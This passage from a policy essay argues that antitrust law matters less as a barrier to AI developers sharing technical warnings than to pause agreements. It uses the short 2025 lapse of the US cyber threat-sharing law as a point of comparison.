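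Antitrust law probably gets more attention in Washington than it deserves as an obstacle to technical warnings, though it would matter much more for an agreement to pause or for discussions of unreleased models. There is a little evidence that legal protection isn't always decisive. Sharing of cyber threat information seems to have suffered only slightly when the 2015 Act first lapsed in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But that lapse was brief, and companies with years of practice at sharing could expect Congress to restore the law. AI developers are still forming these habits, so legal uncertainty may discourage them more.
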